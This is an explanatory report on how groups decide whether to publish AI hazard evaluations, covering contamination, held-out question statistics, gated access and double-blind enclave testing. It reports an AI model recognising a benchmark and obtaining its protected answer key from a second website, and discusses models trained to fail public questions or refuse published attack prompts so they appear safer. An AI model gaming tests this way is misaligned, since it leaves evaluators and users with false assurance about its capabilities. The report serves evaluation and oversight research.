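Western academics face much the same pressures, and NeurIPS and USENIX Security apply the same rules to everyone. American universities usually have no national list like CCF's and rely more on letters from outside experts when deciding on promotion. A widely used test such as HarmBench should therefore help its creators win promotion even if it had appeared at a minor conference. Academics who test closed models also have a legal worry. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service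 discourage independent testing, because a company can suspend the account of anyone who tries to get past its safeguards. More than 350 people signed an open letter asking for protection.

Company researchers need their employer's permission to publish. The *Financial Times*, drawing on interviews, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and could delay "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. METR's account of Anthropic's redactions is firmer evidence of commercial secrecy, because METR read the unredacted text.

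Fear of lawsuits plausibly influences what companies disclose, but this is harder to show. If a developer publishes a test in which its model helps with a weapon, a plaintiff could later use the result to help prove that the developer knew of the danger. Withholding the result is also risky, because a court can order the company to hand it over. Companies are unlikely to say which of these worries decided what went into a system card.

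Staff at government institutes don't depend on paper counts in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute has to persuade ministers, keep developers willing to share unreleased models, and hire researchers who could earn more at those developers. Letting staff publish helps with hiring, since researchers want work they can show to a future employer. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, has less need to let staff publish because the companies that register for its tests want a certificate. Neither explanation comes from a survey of the people involved.

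Some Western funders ask about misuse before they pay for research. In Britain, two public research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, have a joint policy requiring applicants to consider whether others could misuse their work. But public funders also encourage sharing. Since 2023 the US National Institutes of Health has required a plan for sharing data from the research it funds, with justified exceptions. A 2024 US policy on dangerous biological research required closer oversight of certain experiments with pathogens but only encouraged it for work done purely on computers, so it would have left the decision about releasing a set of virology questions largely to the group that wrote them. In May 2025 a presidential order called for replacing that policy.

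## Deciding what to release and what to hold back

A group that can legally publish a hazard evaluation still has to decide how much of it to release. The general arguments are the same in Shanghai and London, but they favor releasing some files and withholding others, so a single decision for the whole evaluation will probably be wrong for some of them.

### The case for openness

Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes. SWE-bench is a public test of whether AI models can repair faults in real software. Because another group had published it, OpenAI could examine the tasks, find that some were impossible, and release an improved selection, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. The new version had faults too. According to OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the company reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, about a sixth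 of the whole test, rejected correct solutions.

The usual reply is that someone other than the public can check a test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, find the argument for public scrutiny compelling, but suggest that an official body could inspect and accredit evaluators instead. They would also let secrecy vary by subject, keeping only the sensitive tests private. Accreditation would catch careless marking, but an inspector might look at a test once, while users of a public test keep finding its faults.

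Openness also helps groups with little money. A small university that couldn't afford to write WMDP's questions can use them, paying only for the computing. Gated access could serve it too, but small and unknown groups have the most trouble proving they are trustworthy.

Defenders can use published attacks to train models to resist them. An evaluator can also warn defenders privately before publishing, as Microsoft's team did with the companies that screen DNA orders. That works when there are few defenders and the evaluator knows who they are. It works less well for a downloadable model, because thousands of companies may be running it and nobody has a list of them.

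Whether to show a test to the developer is a separate question, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne give an example on each side. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Volkswagen knew the American emissions test well enough to build cars that recognised it, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

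### Do developers train on released tests?

AI developers do train their models on published test tasks, though not always on purpose. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the coding test SWE-bench Verified. For some of the tasks, every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original repair or exact details of the problem. Keeping the test private wouldn't have prevented all of this, because the tasks come from public software projects that AI developers use as training data. The hacking test PACEbench has the same weakness, since most of the software flaws it uses were already public.

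In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much a model's score changes when it has already seen the facts a test depends on. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and made the right answer depend on a fact that a model could not work out for itself. He then trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half. Because one copy had seen the fact for each task and the other hadn't, differences in task difficulty could not explain the gap between their scores.

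Training on the test questions raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gains, which ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 points. Changing their structure as well left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points, so a group can't make a leaked test reliable again by paraphrasing it. But Singh repeated each training example 32 times, and a question that a developer collects once from the web would probably have a smaller effect.

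Contamination, where a model has trained on a test, is difficult to detect afterwards. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried several detection methods and reports success in only 201 of 335 cases. None of the methods could reliably identify which part of a test a model had seen. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation test, avoids the problem by keeping all its live questions private and publishing only illustrative ones.

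Publishing questions doesn't always spoil a test. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several mental skills, has some public questions and some private ones. The two sets ranked 47 model configurations in almost the same order, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public set. This comparison covers only models that existed at the time, and the public questions have had more time to enter the training data of later models.

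The effect of contamination also depends on the hazard evaluation. A model trained on questions about dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is, which few developers want. Training on a published set of attack prompts teaches a model to refuse those prompts, so it looks safer than it is. A developer could also train a model to fail the public knowledge questions while leaving related knowledge intact. The last two cases are worse because they produce false reassurance, and developers have a commercial reason to let them happen.

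### Do attackers use released tests?

Misuse of public prompts is much harder to establish than contamination, because attackers don't publish their methods and a prompt copied from a public dataset looks like any other prompt in a company's records. The evidence for misuse is weaker, but that is partly because contamination is easier to study.

In September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that within hours of the release of a free AI tool for security testers, criminals were discussing how to use it against recently disclosed software flaws. The tool was not a hazard evaluation, and talk on a forum doesn't prove that an attack succeeded. But the agent code from a hacking evaluation can be very similar to such a tool, so an evaluator who releases it should expect the same interest.

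People who favour openness can fairly defend publishing HarmBench's requests on the grounds that a determined attacker has other sources and most test questions teach very little. That argument is weak for an agent that already works, because releasing it saves the attacker the effort of building one.

Governments face a similar problem with AI risks in general, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Evaluators have an easier choice in one respect, because they can release withheld results later but can't withdraw published ones. When the danger is unclear, this favours starting with restricted access. The group should also set a date for reviewing the decision, or the review may never happen.

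### The decision for each artefact

The table lists the circumstances that favour each grade of release.

| Artefact | Full release | Partial release | Gated access | Results only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | They cover textbook knowledge or patched flaws | The test should stay useful for years | They reveal which steps of a dangerous task are hard | They are dangerous and nobody can run a gate |
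| Answers | Anyone could look them up | Only a sample of the questions is public | They contain practical knowledge that is hard to find | Together they would serve as instructions |
| Agent code | It works only on practice targets | The attacking part is separable from the rest | Another laboratory needs to repeat the test | It works on real systems |
| Attack prompts | Developers have already fixed the weakness | A few mild examples explain the method | Developers and safety researchers need them for training | They still work on models that anyone can download |
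| Scores | Almost always | Naming a model would direct attackers to it before its developer can respond | The developer needs the details before the public | This is the minimum |

Releasing a random sample of the test questions is usually better than releasing all or none of them. Readers can judge the quality of the test from the sample, and the evaluators can use the rest to test later models. If the evaluators release only the mildest questions, readers get a misleading idea of the test, and the released and withheld questions are no longer comparable.

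A group can release its questions without the answers and run a website that scores other people's submissions, as Tsinghua did for SafetyBench. This protects the answer key, but someone has to maintain the website, and users can work out some of the answers by submitting many slightly different attempts. Limiting the number of submissions slows this down.

A group that withholds the attacking part of its agent code should still publish its rule for what counts as success and the limits it set, such as the 200-attempt limit in the biscuit test. Others can then interpret the scores, though they can't repeat the test exactly.

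Attack prompts lose their danger fastest when they target a closed model, because its developer can block them for every user at once. Delaying publication by a few months may be enough. Delay helps much less with a downloadable model, since old copies keep working and nobody can update them. The group could publish how often each type of prompt succeeded and give the full set of prompts to developers, who can use it to train their next models.

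Evaluators should nearly always publish scores with the model's name, because a government, hospital or company choosing a model can't use an anonymous score. This applies even to downloadable models that refuse almost nothing, despite the risk of drawing attackers' attention to them. Attackers can identify such a model by asking it a few questions, but a company that has built a service on it may never think to check.

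### How many questions to hold out

Suppose a group has written 1,000 questions. It picks 200 at random to publish and holds out the other 800. A model that has never seen any of them has a 50% chance of getting each one right.

Luck alone will move the model's score on each part up or down. The standard error measures the typical size of that movement. For a share of right answers it is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true score and n is the number of questions:

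- Public part: √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.
- Held-out part: √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 800) = 0.018, or 1.8 points.

The group wants to know how large a gap between the two scores could arise by chance. Because the scores vary independently, the standard error of the gap is √(3.54² + 1.77²) = 3.95 points. By chance alone, the gap would stay within 1.96 standard errors, or 7.7 points, about 95% of the time. A larger gap is therefore evidence of contamination at the 95% level.

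If the model gets 116 of the public questions right (58%) and 400 of the held-out ones (50%), the group should be suspicious of the 8-point gap. If it gets only 114 of the public questions right, the gap is 7 points and could easily be luck.

The same calculation for other splits gives these thresholds. The last column shows how many public answers a model would have to memorise to produce the gap, assuming it would have got half of them right anyway.

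| Public / held out | Standard errors | Gap needed | Memorised answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 800 | 3.5 and 1.8 | 7.7 points | 31 of 200 |
| 500 / 500 | 2.2 and 2.2 | 6.2 points | 62 of 500 |
| 800 / 200 | 1.8 and 3.5 | 7.7 points | 124 of 800 |

Publishing 500 questions instead of 200 makes contamination easier to detect, because an even split gives the lowest threshold. But it also opens 300 more questions to misuse and training, and raises the standard error of the uncontaminated score from 1.8 points to 2.2. With 800 questions held out, the group could replace the public part three times and still have 200 private questions. With 500 held out, a single replacement would use them all. For a mildly sensitive test that has to last, these drawbacks outweigh the lower threshold.

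Neither split detects small effects well. Singh measured four main effects, of 3.2, 4.3, 7.2 and 10.7 points. Only the largest exceeds the 7.7-point threshold for 200 public questions, though the 7.2-point effect would also exceed the threshold for the even split. A true effect equal to the threshold would be detected only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. For an 80% chance of detecting contamination, the true effect would have to be about 11 points with 200 public questions, or 9 points with 500. A small gap is therefore not evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

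The calculation assumes that the group divided the questions at random, that each answer is independent of the others, and that nobody outside the group has seen the held-out part. If the questions come in sets of five about the same experiment, one misunderstanding can make all five answers wrong, and the real threshold is higher than 7.7 points. The threshold also depends on the true score, and at 80% it falls to 6.2 points for the 200/800 split. A group that checks 20 clean models should expect about one false alarm.

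A random split can still make one part slightly easier by chance. The group can check this by testing a model finished before the questions came out. If the old model's scores on the two parts differ by 3 points and the new model's differ by 9, about 6 points need another explanation. The threshold applies in both directions, so it also flags a model that does suspiciously badly on the public part, as it might if its developer had trained it to fail those questions.

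The third assumption fails when the group tests a closed model in the usual way, because the questions go to the developer's computers. Some developers promise not to keep the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators may be unable to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, responded by using a "semi-private" set for closed models and keeping another set fully private. The group with 800 held-out questions could do the same, sending 400 to closed models and using the other 400 only on models it runs itself.

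### How release goes wrong

Gated access fails if nobody handles the applications. At a university, that job may fall to one doctoral student. If ten people apply each week and each application takes half an hour, the student does five hours of unpaid work a week. When the student graduates, applications go unanswered, and a test that the paper lists as available on request becomes results-only in practice. Honest newcomers lose access, while anyone who got the files earlier still has them. An institution should be responsible for access, with a deadline for replies and a plan for handing the files over, as IBBIS has for the protein data.

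Deleting a file doesn't remove the copies. People download datasets, include them in larger collections and upload them to mirror sites, so removing a file from GitHub mostly inconveniences careful users who follow the official link. Copies can also make it easier to get around a file's protection. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that Anthropic's model recognised a public test while taking it and obtained the protected answers. The Decoder reported that the model couldn't use the first copy of the answers it found, so it got a second from another website.

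Licences do little to control how tests are used once copies are circulating. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the same problem with model weights, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for military purposes in China although their licence banned it. They recommend releasing models in tiers, with access widening as developers show that the models are safe. Tiers suit tests too, because a group can widen access to a file later but can't narrow it again.

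Readers can't check some claims about withheld material, such as a group's statement that it held out 800 questions and that models did equally well on them. The group can support such a claim by publishing a hash of the held-out file, a short code calculated from its contents, on the day it releases the paper. Changing a single letter in the file would produce a different code, so an auditor who later sees the file can confirm that the group hasn't swapped the questions. The hash doesn't prove that the questions are good, but it costs nothing and reveals nothing useful about their content.

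### Testing a model without showing it the test

Holding back questions works best if the evaluator can use them on every model without revealing them. This is easy with a downloadable model, because the evaluator can run it on its own computers. With a closed model, either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer or the developer sends its model to the evaluator, and each has good reason to refuse. A neutral third party could hold both the questions and the model, but the two sides would have to agree on who that should be, and the developer would have to give up some control.

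A secure enclave replaces most of the trust in a third party with trust in a chip. The chip encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One side rents a computer with a suitable chip and starts the agreed software on it.
2. The chip signs a record of exactly which software is running, and both sides check the record.
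3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, and a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. After both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Falcon, Wagh and colleagues, reports an early trial in 2024 involving the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side risked exposing confidential information.

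The first test using material that was actually secret came two years later. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute separately tested the model with its own prompts on harmful content. Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software.

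In principle, the evaluator only has to believe that the chip's maker and the cloud company won't conspire against it. In the pilot it had to trust Google much more, because Google owned the model, rented out the computer and ran the service that verified the chip's record. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the Gemini code was proprietary, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. The pilot is good evidence that the method works technically, but weaker evidence that it would protect questions from a developer that badly wanted to see them.

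The pilot was also small, using one Nvidia H100 chip and a light model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this kind of protection did not yet work across several AI chips, which the largest models need. Hacking tests are harder too, because the practice targets would have to be inside the enclave with the model. Speed is less of a concern. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a similar system on ordinary processors at 21.7 times the cost of running the model on an AI chip, but Trask and colleagues put the extra computing on the H100 at under 5%, and lawyers and code reviewers now take more time than the encryption.

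Schnabl and colleagues add a public log that records the result together with hashes of the model and the test. Users can later confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested, so a developer can't submit a cautious version for testing and sell a different one.

### Could Chinese and Western bodies both use it?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes an ideal in which the evaluator can't see the model's parameters and the developer can't see which tests the evaluator runs. According to the paper, such infrastructure is possible, but researchers still need to decide how much access each kind of evaluation needs and build efficient systems. The contributors include staff from CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. They all took part as individuals,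 so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything. None of the contributors is from CAISI, the American government's testing body, though its parent agency, NIST, has announced its own work with OpenMined's software.

China would usually gain more from an enclave than Britain would, because British testers can already run secret questions on downloadable Chinese models, while Chinese testers can't do the same with Claude or Gemini. American companies would take on most of the risk. Closed Chinese models such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are an exception, since British testers can't download them.

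Trust in the chip is the main obstacle. The H100 is American, as are the Intel and AMD processors that offer similar protection, so CAICT would have to believe that their makers would not help the American government read its questions. Even without the makers' help, a well-funded state may be able to defeat the protections in existing AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

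Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each side can rely on the result from the chip it trusts. If a suitable Chinese chip existed, this would settle arguments about the score. But it would also make leaks more likely, because each chip would hold both the model and the questions, and one compromised chip would be enough to expose them. Two rivals could use the method to get an honest score on material that neither would mind losing, but they couldn't safely use it for detailed questions about pathogens.

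Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They think rivals would find it harder to cooperate on joint evaluations and shared infrastructure than on shared protocols and verification research, partly because a partner could learn sensitive information or hide a backdoor in a joint system. To reduce the risk of backdoors, they suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. They cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The equivalent for AI would be an enclave that releases only an agreed set of scores.

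A realistic first attempt would use a test that could leak without doing harm, such as 300 unpublished prompts about fraud, which CAICT could replace if it had to. CAICT could send them to an enclave in Singapore, whose institute has already used the system, and learn how often Gemini refuses them. Running the test outside China would also avoid the American export controls on advanced chips. If the prompts stayed secret, both sides would have some experience before trying anything more sensitive.

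Google would have to agree to let CAICT, a Chinese ministry's think tank, test its model, and the American government might object. CAICT's secrecy office would have to decide whether uploading an encrypted file to a foreign computer counts as releasing it. A hacking test that contained an unpatched flaw would be even harder to approve, because China's ban on giving such flaws to foreigners has no exception for encryption.
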